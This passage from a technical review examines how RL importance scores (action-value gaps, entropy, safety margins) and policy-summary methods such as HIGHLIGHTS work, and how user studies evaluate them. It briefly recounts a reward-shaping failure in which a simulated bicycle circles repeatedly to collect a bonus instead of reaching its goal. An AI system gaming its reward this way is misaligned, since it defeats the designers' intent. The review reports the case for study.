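They estimated this for agents playing two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider, in which the player shoots at enemy ships:

1. Run the game up to time t and save its state.
2. Let the agent play on for 459 steps and add up its discounted rewards. With γ = 0.99, later rewards count for less than 1% of their original value.
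3. Return to the saved state, force n random actions, and let the agent play the remaining steps. Repeat this at least ten times, until the average loss is accurate to within 0.2 with 95% confidence.
4. Subtract the average return of the disrupted runs from the return of the normal run.

They did this for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions, at one moment in each of 1,000 games per agent. Collecting the data for two games and two agents per game took about a week on one computer. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it is more practical for checking a score than for monitoring a working robot.

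If an agent takes one random action but otherwise always takes the best action, true criticality equals the best-mean gap calculated from correct action values. But Grushin and colleagues measured the loss in the game, while the usual gap is calculated from the agent's own estimates.

*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a shorter earlier paper, explains why it uses random actions instead of the ones the agent considers worst. The agent's ranking may be wrong, so the action it ranks last may not be bad. Forcing that action could make a dangerous state appear safe.

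They also rejected the variance of the returns as a definition. In their example, an agent has 21 actions, and its preferred one is worth 100. If the others are all worth −100, ignoring the policy loses 200, and the variance is about 1,814. If the 21 values are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a random action loses only 100 on average, but the variance is about 3,667.

True criticality still depends on the agent acting sensibly. Suppose a faulty robot always steps off the stair edge and gets a return of −90. A random action there would return −15.25 on average, so the true criticality is −90 − (−15.25) = −74.75, which means that acting at random would be better than following the policy. Ranking states from highest to lowest true criticality would put this one near the bottom, but a developer looking for faults should start with the most negative values.

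### How well the gap predicted the loss

Grushin and colleagues tested a different score for each type of agent. For agents trained with APE-X, which learns action values, they used the best-worst gap. For agents trained with A3C, which output action probabilities, they used the logarithm of the highest probability minus the logarithm of the lowest.

Grushin and colleagues call the relationship between the scores and true criticality noisy and weak. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action had little effect unless the score was above 5. With up to four random actions, many moments had a true criticality of about zero even at the highest scores. With 16 random actions, the loss was noticeable at scores as low as 1.

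When Grushin and colleagues forced an A3C agent to take four random actions in Pong, true criticality didn't rise steadily with the agent's importance score. The network's estimates of importance seemed too low for states with scores between 4 and 8. Yet the agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, so an agent can play almost perfectly and still rank the importance of moments poorly.

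Some of the mismatch would remain even if the agents' values were correct, because states with the same best-worst gap can have very different best-mean gaps. With several random actions, the result also depends on the states that follow. Also testing the best-mean gap would help separate these effects from errors in the values.

Grushin and colleagues also removed the 5% of their data with the highest scores before plotting the relationship, because data there were sparse and noisy. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a summary of five clips from thousands of states comes from this part of the range. Their plots therefore provide little evidence about how reliable the highest scores are.

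### From scores to safety margins

Even a weak score can help a supervisor if its errors are predictable. Grushin and colleagues used their data to turn each score into a safety margin, the largest number of random actions that should keep the expected loss within a chosen limit. They set the margin so that the true criticality would exceed the limit in only about 5% of cases.

For example, suppose the limit is a loss of 1. Among past moments with scores similar to the current one, two random actions caused a loss above this limit in 3% of cases, and four did so in 12%. If only two and four actions were tested, the safety margin is two. When the score often fails to identify dangerous moments, the method gives smaller margins, so a supervisor may get many unnecessary warnings.

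On held-out data, the true criticality exceeded the predicted 95% limit in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. The margins were therefore about as reliable as intended, although the scores they were based on were noisy.

Grushin and colleagues also checked whether the margins fell shortly before the agents lost a ship in Beamrider. The table shows the averages over 100 games.

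| Loss limit | Agent | 1 step before loss | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

The A3C margins were already well below their average four steps before the loss, while the APE-X margins, which came from the best-worst gap, were still close to theirs. Such a late signal could be useful in a HIGHLIGHTS summary, because each clip includes the 29 states before the selected one, but a human supervisor would have almost no time to react to it.

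Just before 47% of the A3C agent's losses, its score was in the top 5% of all its scores. The same was true of 22% of the APE-X agent's losses. A score unrelated to the losses would give about 5%, so both scores contained information about when the agents would lose. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of the A3C agent's decisions could potentially prevent almost half of its losses. But the APE-X agent's score, which is the closest to the one in HIGHLIGHTS, missed 78% of the losses at this cut-off.

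The two agents learned in different ways and may have lost their ships in different situations, so the difference between 47% and 22% doesn't show that probabilities make a better score than action values. The estimate of preventable losses also assumes a supervisor could still save the ship one step before its destruction. Grushin and colleagues didn't test this with people and list a user study as future work.

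### Checking scores by disrupting selected steps

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) identifies important moments without using action values. It trains a model to predict the final reward of a run from its states and actions. The model's last stage is a weighted sum with one weight for each time step, and the steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

The method needs only recordings of states, actions and rewards, so errors in the agent's value estimates can't affect it directly. But a step can help predict the result without influencing it. If the delivery robot is already falling at step 80, that step strongly predicts a bad result, although no action there would make a difference. Saulières describes an EDGE explanation of a lost game of Pong in which coloured bars mark how important each moment was for the defeat. A viewer would still have to work out at which of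 these moments the agent could have saved the point.

Guo and colleagues report that EDGE identified important steps more accurately than the alternatives in three games. Their fidelity test replaces the agent's actions at the selected steps with random ones and measures the effect on the final reward. Grushin and colleagues note that, in limited scenarios, EDGE outperformed a score based on the difference between an agent's highest and lowest action probabilities. This is some evidence against a score similar to the best-worst gap, but it does not test the gap itself.

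Fidelity tests are good at exposing harmless states with high scores, but Grushin and colleagues point out that the tests are much less likely to reveal dangerous states with low scores, because they disrupt only the steps that a method selects. Suppose a run contains ten moments when a mistake would be fatal. If the test disrupts one step, a method that finds only one of these moments can do as well as one that finds all ten.

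In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) used random actions to learn the importance scores. They trained a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent follows its policy or takes a random action. The mask has to replace some actions while keeping the agent's total reward as close as possible to its original level. A state counts as important if the mask rarely replaces the agent's action there.

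In Pong, for example, the mask can replace actions while the ball is travelling towards the opponent. If it did so just before the ball reached the agent's paddle, the agent would probably lose the point. This approach doesn't need the agent's action values or access to its network, but training the mask requires many new games.

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten tasks, including Pong and the strategy game StarCraft II, and report much higher fidelity than existing methods. They say some earlier methods have low fidelity because an agent's value function doesn't always reflect how much a state matters for the final reward. This criticism applies most clearly to methods that select states with high values. Action-value gaps compare actions within a state, so they need a separate test.

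The mask may also miss important states, because its training compares total rewards. Suppose random actions lose 5 points in one state but gain 5 in another, where the agent's policy is faulty. The total doesn't change, so the mask could learn to replace the actions in both states. Both would then appear unimportant, even though the choice of action affects the reward in each. *RICE* (2024) reports similar fidelity to StateMask with a mask that is much more efficient to train. It uses the important states to improve agents through further training.

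*CARL* (2025), which concentrates the training of language-model agents on actions in highly critical states, found clearly higher action entropy in those states than in less critical ones. This conflicts with the entropy criterion, which selects states with low entropy. CARL estimates entropy by sampling actions, since a language model can produce an unlimited number of them.

The entropy criterion assumes that the agent has already learned which actions are good. An agent that is still learning may give similar probabilities to several actions even though only one of them works, so low entropy does not reliably identify its critical states.

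## How do the criteria depend on the scale of the reward?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which states have the largest action-value gaps, but it can change which states have the lowest entropy. Some other changes that designers make to rewards, such as clipping large ones or adding bonuses that speed up learning, leave every gap unchanged, while others reorder the states. Comparing two agents is even harder because their action values may be in different units.

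### Multiplying every reward

An action value is a discounted sum of rewards, so multiplying every reward by c multiplies every action value by c. If c is positive, the best action stays the best, and for all three gaps:

new gap = c × old gap

The states keep their order, so a summary of the five highest-scoring states stays the same. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV only compares one score with another, so its choices don't change either.

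A fixed threshold has to be rescaled along with the rewards. Suppose the delivery robot's rewards are in euros and a state counts as critical if its best-worst gap is above 20. Only the stair edge qualifies, with a gap of 100. If a programmer switches the rewards to cents but leaves the threshold at 20, the open floor's gap rises from 0.5 to 50 and it qualifies too, although the robot and the building are the same. The loss limits in Grushin and colleagues' safety margins are also in units of reward, so they would need to be converted too.

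This reasoning assumes correct action values. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in many algorithms the size of each training update is proportional to the returns, so a learning rate that suits one reward scale may not suit another. An agent retrained with rewards in cents could therefore learn better or worse than before, and its gaps might not be exactly 100 times as large.

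### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and repeating this indefinitely earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle with a similar bonus rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

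Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bicycle now earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential but pays it back on returning. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to:

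(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Neighbouring terms cancel, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma. What remains depends only on the state where the run starts, so for every action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the action values in a state shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. If the stair edge has a potential of 50, its values change from 10, 10, 9 and −90 to −40, −40, −41 and −140, and the gap between the best and worst is still 100. Klassen notes that the equation holds for any policy, so it also covers agents that haven't found the best one. Entropy doesn't change either if the temperature stays the same.

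Shaping can still change scores that compare different states. Last-state importance, which Amitai and colleagues used in COViz, subtracts one state's value from another's, so shaping changes it whenever the two states have different potentials. The same is true of the factor Clifford F and colleagues prefer, the state's value relative to the goal's.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive scaling, no other change to the rewards preserves the best policy in every possible task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result by working out the full set of changes that preserve the best policy. A change that preserves the best policy can still alter the gaps. If the fatal action at the stair edge were worth −40 instead of −90, the robot would behave the same way, but the gap would be 50 instead of 100.

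The equation for Q′ describes converged values. In the earlier example, the untried spinning action kept its initial value of 0 and created a false gap of 10 on the open floor. With a potential of −50 there, the other four values would settle near 60, so the false gap would also be about 60.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that initial action values can strongly affect how quickly an agent learns. They shaped the reward in a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential, which is the best achievable value of each state. An agent whose action values all started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

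### Adding a constant to every step

If a task never ends, adding c to the reward at every step adds the same amount to every action value:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every action value by 10, so the gaps between them don't change. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as reward shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1).

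The equivalence does not hold in tasks that end, because the final state must have a potential of zero. The agent collects the bonus more times if its action makes the episode longer. The table shows the effect of giving the driver at the motorway exit a bonus for every minute on the road, in addition to the usual −1, with γ = 1 and the two journey times fixed at 10 and 25 minutes.

| Bonus per minute | Value of taking the exit | Value of driving on | Gap |
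|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −25 | 15 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −12.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 15 |

With a bonus of 1, the exit no longer matters. With a bonus of 2, it matters as much as it did at first, but missing it is now the better choice. The gap is 15 both at first and with the bonus of 2, so a viewer could discover the reversal only by watching what the driver does.

### Clipping and compressing rewards

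Scores vary enormously across Atari games, so the original deep Q-network clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 to make one set of training settings work for all the games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. In Pac-Man, a pellet worth 10 points, a power pellet worth 50 and an edible ghost worth 200 all become 1.

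Clipping rewards can reverse the order in which the action-value gap ranks two states. Suppose a game is about to end. At one junction, Pac-Man can catch an edible ghost or get nothing, and at another he can eat five pellets or get nothing. Without discounting, the gaps are 200 and 50. After clipping, they are 1 and 5, so the pellet junction now ranks above the ghost junction.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports such a change in behaviour in Ms. Pac-Man. An agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while an agent trained on the full rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Gap-based summaries of the two agents would probably show different scenes. Both could be accurate, because each gap measures how much the choice of action matters under the rewards that the agent trained on. But someone who cares about the game's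 own score might watch the summary of the clipped-reward agent and conclude that ghosts hardly matter.

The second agent used Pop-Art, which rescales the training targets to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. At any moment, this multiplies all the gaps by the same number, but that number changes during training, which is a problem if HIGHLIGHTS runs while the agent is still learning. A gap of 2 in rescaled units equals 10 points when the standard deviation is 5, and 100 points when it has risen to 50. The algorithm would have to convert each gap back to points before storing it.

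Many later Atari agents compress large action values more than small ones. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that such methods shrink large errors and leave small ones alone, which shifts the emphasis of learning. They can also reorder gaps. As a simple illustration, suppose the compression takes the square root:

- **First state:** values of 10,000 and 9,800 become 100 and about 99, so the gap shrinks from 200 to 1.
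- **Second state:** values of 100 and 36 become 10 and 6, so the gap shrinks from 64 to 4.

The second state now has the larger gap. Undoing the compression before calculating the gaps removes most of the distortion, but the result is only approximate if the returns are random.

### Changing the weights or the discount

Most rewards combine several aims. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each minute of delay and w points for each scratch. A wrong move at the narrow door delays it by ten minutes, while a wrong move at a kerb causes two scratches. The gap at the door is therefore 10 for any w, while the gap at the kerb is 2 when w = 1 and 20 when w = 10. A summary that puts the largest gap first would start with the door when w = 1 and the kerb when w = 10, even though the robot could behave identically in both cases.

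Changing the discount factor can also reorder states. Suppose one mistake loses 5 points immediately and another loses 20 points ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the second has the larger gap, because 20 × 0.9¹⁰ is about 7. With γ = 0.8, its gap shrinks to about 2.1, so the first mistake ranks higher. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that researchers train many agents with one discount and evaluate them with another. A summary based on the training discount can then leave out mistakes whose delayed losses matter in the evaluation.

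### Entropy depends on reward and temperature together

Entropy depends on action-value differences divided by the temperature, so multiplying the values by 10 has the same effect on entropy as dividing the temperature by 10. The table shows the entropy in each of the robot's four states at temperature 1 after all their action values are multiplied by the same number.

| Multiplier | Open floor | Stair edge | Narrow door | Already falling |
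|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.386 | 1.098 | 1.268 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 1.371 | 1.017 | 0.002 | 1.386 |
| 10 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 1.386 |
| 20 | 0.178 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 1.386 |

With a multiplier of 10, the open floor and the stair edge have nearly the same entropy. With a multiplier of 20, the open floor looks much more critical because the robot takes the best action there 96% of the time, even though the best and worst actions differ by only 0.5 in the original units. The stair edge's entropy stays at 0.693 because two actions there are equally good.

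With a multiplier of 0.1, the stair edge has the lowest entropy of all. When the temperature is high compared with the differences between n action values, entropy is approximately:

H(s) ≈ ln n − (variance of the action values)/(2τ²)

At high temperatures, low entropy marks states where the action values vary widely, including those with one disastrous action. At low temperatures, it marks states with a single best action, even if that action is only slightly better than the next. The same criterion can select dangerous states from one agent and states where the preference is trivial from another. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln n, doesn't prevent this, because all four states have the same maximum.

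The table changes only the scale of the values. If the robot retrained on rewards 20 times as large, its values wouldn't simply be 20 times as large, because they include future entropy bonuses, which wouldn't grow with the rewards. Multiplying the temperature by 20 too would scale the bonuses equally and leave the policy unchanged. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) likewise attributes the amount of exploration to the ratio of temperature to reward scale.

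In *Soft Actor-Critic*, the policy became nearly uniform when rewards were small and failed to exploit them. With large rewards, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution. A threshold that selects low-entropy states could select almost none from the first agent and almost all from the second. The reward multiplier was the only setting that needed tuning for each task. Its best value was 5 for four simulated walking and running robots, and 10 or 20 for two versions of a humanoid. *Meta-SAC* (2020) lists fixed temperatures of 0.2 for three of those robots and 0.05 for a humanoid, which are the reciprocals of the multipliers 5 and 20.

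### Automatic temperature tuning

Haarnoja and colleagues developed their automatic tuning because a good temperature is hard to choose by hand. The size of the rewards differs between tasks and also changes during training as the agent improves. Their version solves this problem instead:

maximise expected reward, subject to average entropy ≥ target

The temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. Multiplying every reward by 20 doesn't change which policies meet the target or which of them gets the most reward, so the best policy stays the same and the temperature settles at 20 times its old value. In theory, the entropy ranking therefore doesn't depend on reward scale, though neural networks only approximate the solution.

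The target applies to the average entropy across states, so that entropy can still differ between them. Haarnoja and colleagues reject a fixed entropy in every state because the policy should be more deterministic where good and bad actions clearly differ. If entropy were the same in every state, it also couldn't be used to identify critical states.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes automatic tuning as the usual practice in modern soft actor-critic. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this adds a new setting, the target entropy. The targets in *Meta-SAC* are −3, −6, −8 and −17 for robots with 3, 6, 8 and 17 action dimensions, so they depend on the number of dimensions and not on how dangerous the task is. If each dimension runs from −1 to 1, a target of −1 per dimension gives the same entropy as choosing evenly across a width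 of 0.37 within that range.

The temperature then depends on which states the agent visits. Suppose two delivery robots have the same action values and the same target entropy of 0.69. One spends half its time at narrow doors, where its entropy is close to zero, so it needs an entropy of about 1.4 on the open floor to reach the target, and its temperature settles slightly above 1. The other never leaves the open floor, so its entropy there has to be 0.69 and its temperature settles near 0.1. With an entropy threshold of 1, the open floor would count as critical for the second robot but not for the first.

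### Putting scores on a common scale

Since raw gaps depend on the units of reward, researchers have tried several ways of normalising them. The table applies three of these to the robot's four states. The last row shows how far the best action's value is above the average of all the action values in the state, measured in standard deviations of those values.

| Score | Open floor | Stair edge | Narrow door | Already falling |
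|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst gap | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Gap divided by the range of all values | 0.005 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rank of the gap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Best action, standardised within the state | 1.26 | 0.59 | 1.73 | Undefined |

The range of all values is the highest action value in any visited state minus the lowest, which here is 10 − (−90) = 100. Dividing by this range cancels any positive scaling of the reward and keeps the order of the states. It also discards the absolute size of the stakes, so an agent with little to lose still has scores that span the full scale.

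A single extreme value can also change the range a lot. If another robot has never been near stairs and its values run only from 0 to 10, the same narrow door scores 1 instead of 0.1. Badly underestimating an action's value can also stretch the range, as can potential-based shaping, which shifts the values of different states by different amounts.

Ranking states by score is more robust to changes in the scale of the reward. For example, the 10% cut-off that Huang and colleagues used in their driving study works with any unit of reward. But ranking discards the distances between scores. The top two states would have ranks 1 and 2 whether their action-value gaps were 100 and 10 or 10.1 and 10.

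Standardising action values within a state discards the stakes, so multiplying all of one state's values by a thousand wouldn't change its score. The open floor scores more than twice as much as the stair edge because its best action stands out more from a set of nearly identical values. Clifford F and colleagues multiplied the chosen action's standardised value by the gap instead of using it alone, so their score depends on both the stakes and the units of reward.

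### Comparing two agents

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) had to put two agents on the same scale. Their DISAGREEMENTS method shows a viewer where the agents would act differently. One agent plays while the method checks at each step what the other would do. If their choices differ, the second agent plays on separately for five steps in the video game Frogger or ten on a simulated motorway. The method then returns to the point of disagreement and follows the first agent again. The agents later swap roles.

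Amitai and Amir point out that the two agents' action values may not be on the same scale. Although they describe their solution as dividing by the maximum, their formula also subtracts the minimum:

Q′ = (Q − lowest Q)/(highest Q − lowest Q)

This puts each agent's values between 0 and 1. A state's value is the sum of the two agents' normalised values for it, and the importance of a disagreement is the difference in this sum between the states where the two paths end. If the agents' values are 0.9 and 0.7 at the end of the first path, and 0.4 and 0.3 at the end of the second, the importance is 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9.

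Adding the values favours disagreements in which both agents would rate the same outcome as better. If each agent gives its own outcome 0.9 and the other's 0.4, both sums are 1.3 and the importance is zero, even though each agent clearly prefers its own outcome. Adding the values therefore suits a viewer who wants to know which agent makes mistakes, but is less suitable for comparing agents with different aims, such as the motorway agents in the same study, one of which was rewarded for speed and keeping right and another for staying far from other cars.

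The normalisation can also give the two agents unequal influence. If one agent's range is 100 because it once reached a disastrous state and the other's is 10, a difference of 10 points becomes 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second.

A more direct solution would be to choose one reward function that reflects what the viewer cares about and estimate both agents' action values under it. A gap of 10 would then mean the same loss for either agent. This requires new test runs in which the agents try different actions, and it discards information about what each agent learned to treat as important. Someone deciding which of two cars to ride in probably needs the common reward, while a developer looking for faults in one of them needs that car's own action values.

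## Do these summaries help people tell a better agent from a worse one?

In most experiments, people who watched clips with large action-value gaps picked the better agent more often than people who watched random clips. Most of this evidence comes from Pacman, where the advantage was moderate. A driving study found no significant advantage, and gap-based summaries did badly when viewers had to compare agents that all played reasonably well. A summary usually has only five clips, so one misleading clip can change what many viewers conclude.

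### Choosing a Pacman player

Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The 200-game and 400-game agents are the hardest pair to tell apart because they are closest in skill, and the 200-game and 2,000-game agents are the easiest.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After reading the rules of the game and passing a quiz, they saw two summaries side by side, one for each agent, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents on top of a base payment of $1.50. The clips didn't show the score, so people had to judge the play itself. Each person compared all three pairs of agents with each of three summary methods, making nine choices in total.

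The first experiment had 40 participants and compared basic HIGHLIGHTS with the First and Random baselines. The second had 48 and replaced First with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The table gives the main results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio is the odds with the first method divided by the odds with the second.

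| Experiment | Methods compared | Agent pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS and First | All | 12.09 |
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS and Random | All | 2.38 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS and Random | All | 3.06 |
| 2 | DIV and Random | All | 5.15 |
| 2 | DIV and HIGHLIGHTS | 200 and 400 games | 4.2 |

If viewers of random clips were right 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that HIGHLIGHTS viewers were right 78% of the time. On the scale Amir and Amir use, a ratio between 1.5 and 3 is a small effect and one above 5 is large.

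The largest ratio in the table is partly due to how bad the First summaries were. They were especially misleading for the easiest pair. Many participants thought the best agent played riskily, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. The comparison with random clips is therefore a better measure of what selecting by importance adds.

That comparison contains a misprint. The paper gives p = 0.001 for the first experiment, but the chi-square value beside it, 6.93, corresponds to p ≈ 0.008. The result is still statistically significant, and the second experiment found a similar advantage with new participants.

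In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the closest pair was hard to tell apart with any summary, while the difference in the easiest pair was obvious even from random clips. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was better than random clips for all three pairs.

### What variety added

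DIV was significantly better than basic HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Huber and colleagues later described the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games as the hardest pair, but the original results don't support this.

People who saw the basic summaries did worse on the hardest pair in the second experiment than in the first, which made DIV look better by comparison. DIV's advantage was still significant when Amir and Amir pooled the basic summaries' results from both experiments.

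The reasons participants gave show that they noticed the ghosts catching Pacman in the DIV summary of the weakest agent, and Pacman eating ghosts in the summary of the slightly better one. These clips pointed to the right answer, but the better agent presumably got caught sometimes too. If its summary had included such a clip and the weaker agent's had not, the same reasoning would have led people to choose the wrong agent.

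Different participants could see different random summaries, but they all seem to have watched the same DIV clips of each agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these particular clips helped. To find out whether DIV reliably produces helpful clips, researchers would have to run it on several separate recordings of each agent and show the resulting summaries to different people.

### Confidence didn't follow accuracy

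Someone who relies on a summary also needs to know when it isn't enough to judge by. In the first experiment, when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. For the other two pairs of agents, accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people were significantly more confident with random clips for one pair and with HIGHLIGHTS for the other. The paper calls both pairs "low-difficulty", so it isn't clear which was which.

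The second experiment's results were also mixed. HIGHLIGHTS viewers were more accurate than viewers of random clips but no more confident. Compared with basic HIGHLIGHTS, DIV increased confidence for both the hardest and the easiest pair of agents, but improved accuracy only for the hardest.

Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. A viewer who has seen five clips of successful escapes can't tell whether the agent escapes nine times in ten or half the time. Amir and Amir therefore recommend giving people more information about the summary and letting them explore the agent's behaviour in other states.

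### Recognising what an agent is trying to do

Huber and colleagues tested DIV summaries of their three Atari Pacman agents, which had the same amount of training but different rewards. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pellets, and one had an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to add saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that contributed most to the network's decision, in this case in green. Each participant saw either random clips or clips selected by DIV, with or without saliency maps, which made four groups. The 2020 version of the paper reports 134 participants, while a 2022 summary by Huber and colleagues reports 133, with 33 or 34 in each group.

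Each agent had ten random summaries, so that one unusually good or bad set of clips wouldn't decide the result. As in the earlier experiments, viewers couldn't see the score.

Participants watched a summary of each agent and described its strategy in their own words. They also chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to the agent, from a list of six that included power pellets, ghosts and Pacman himself. Two of the researchers had decided in advance how to score the answers. For the power-pellet agent, for example, choosing power pellets or Pacman earned a point each, and any other choice lost one. Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would like to play on their behalf. The correct answer was the agent with the higher average game score.

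| Result | Random clips | DIV clips | Random clips with maps | DIV clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices of agent | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Total score for choosing objects | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips without saliency maps did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. Those who saw DIV clips without maps were right about seven times in ten. The difference was significant (p = 0.014), with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.3. This effect size is the probability that a randomly picked DIV viewer scores higher than a randomly picked viewer of random clips, minus the probability that the DIV viewer scores lower. A value of 0.3 could mean, for example, that the DIV viewer scores higher 55% of the time, lower 25% of the time and the same 20% of the time. Among people who also saw saliency maps, the effect was 0.13 and not significant.

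The results for choosing objects were stronger, with effect sizes of 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them. The effect was larger with maps because people who saw random clips with maps scored half as high as those who saw random clips without them, while DIV viewers scored almost the same either way. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved scores, so they didn't establish whether this drop was more than chance.

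DIV viewers were also better at naming the agents' goals in their written descriptions. This may be because gaps often peak just before an agent collects a reward. High-gap clips of the power-pellet agent would then tend to show it near a power pellet, making its goal easy to guess.

Saliency maps seemed to give people a different kind of information. Participants who saw them were more likely to realise that the agents mainly used the area around Pacman. Among participants who saw DIV clips, written descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088). People in the map groups mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the explanations they gave for their answers about strategy. Some participants found it hard to follow in a moving video or didn't know how to interpret it. One wasn't sure whether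 an agent that "looked" around the whole board was better than one that focused on a small area.

### Showing the reward behind each action

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with something easier to interpret. Their agents learned a separate action value for each kind of reward and added these up to choose an action:

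Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

For a car, the parts might be the rewards expected from speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-most lane. A bar chart of these parts shows which reward makes an action attractive to the agent.

The researchers ran one experiment with four agents on a simulated motorway and another with three agents in Atari Pacman. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, which left 127 participants in the first experiment and 159 in the second. Participants judged each agent's priorities by saying, for each pair of rewards, which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

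One group of participants saw clips chosen by action-value gap, and another saw clips chosen at random. Two more groups saw bar charts for states chosen in the same two ways. These groups saw still images instead of clips because charts are hard to read while a video is playing.

The charts significantly improved people's answers in both experiments. Gap-based clips were better than random clips in Pacman (p = 0.002), but not significantly better on the motorway. When people had the charts, the way the researchers had selected the states made no significant difference overall.

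The charts had an advantage in this task because they display what an agent expects from each reward, which is almost exactly what participants had to work out. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well. A chart would be less useful to someone who wants to know how often a car crashes, since an agent can place a high value on avoiding crashes and still be bad at avoiding them.

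They suggest that gap-based clips didn't help on the motorway because the agents had few different ways to behave there. The scoring formula could be another reason. In Pacman they used the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, but on the motorway they used the gap between the best and worst. A crash ended the run and lost the car all its later rewards, so this gap was probably largest when a crash was close. All four agents had good reason to avoid crashing, so clips of these moments would show what they had in common instead of whether they preferred speed or the right-most lane.

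Septon and colleagues also report that adding summaries to the charts helped when an agent only slightly preferred one thing to another. In one of their two examples, a motorway agent called Fast and Furious earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. In the other, the Blue Ghost agent in Pacman valued edible ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pellets. The table shows how often people judged these preferences correctly.

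| Agent | Random clips | Gap-based clips | Random states with charts | Gap-based states with charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Blue Ghost | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

This is weak evidence. For Fast and Furious, the 95% confidence intervals overlap a lot, running from 41% to 69% with gap-based states and charts and from 34% to 54% with random states and charts. For the Blue Ghost agent, even the best group did no better than guessing. These are also two examples from a larger set of agents and questions, where some differences of this size would probably appear by chance. An experiment with many agents whose preferences differ by known amounts could test the idea properly.

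### Comparing agents that all play well

Two competent agents will often act alike in the most important states. Suppose two delivery robots both stay safe at the stair edge and get through the narrow door, but one wastes a lot of time on the open floor. High-gap clips of the two could look identical, because they would leave out the open floor, where the gap is only 0.5. Amitai and Amir gave this problem as a reason for developing their DISAGREEMENTS method.

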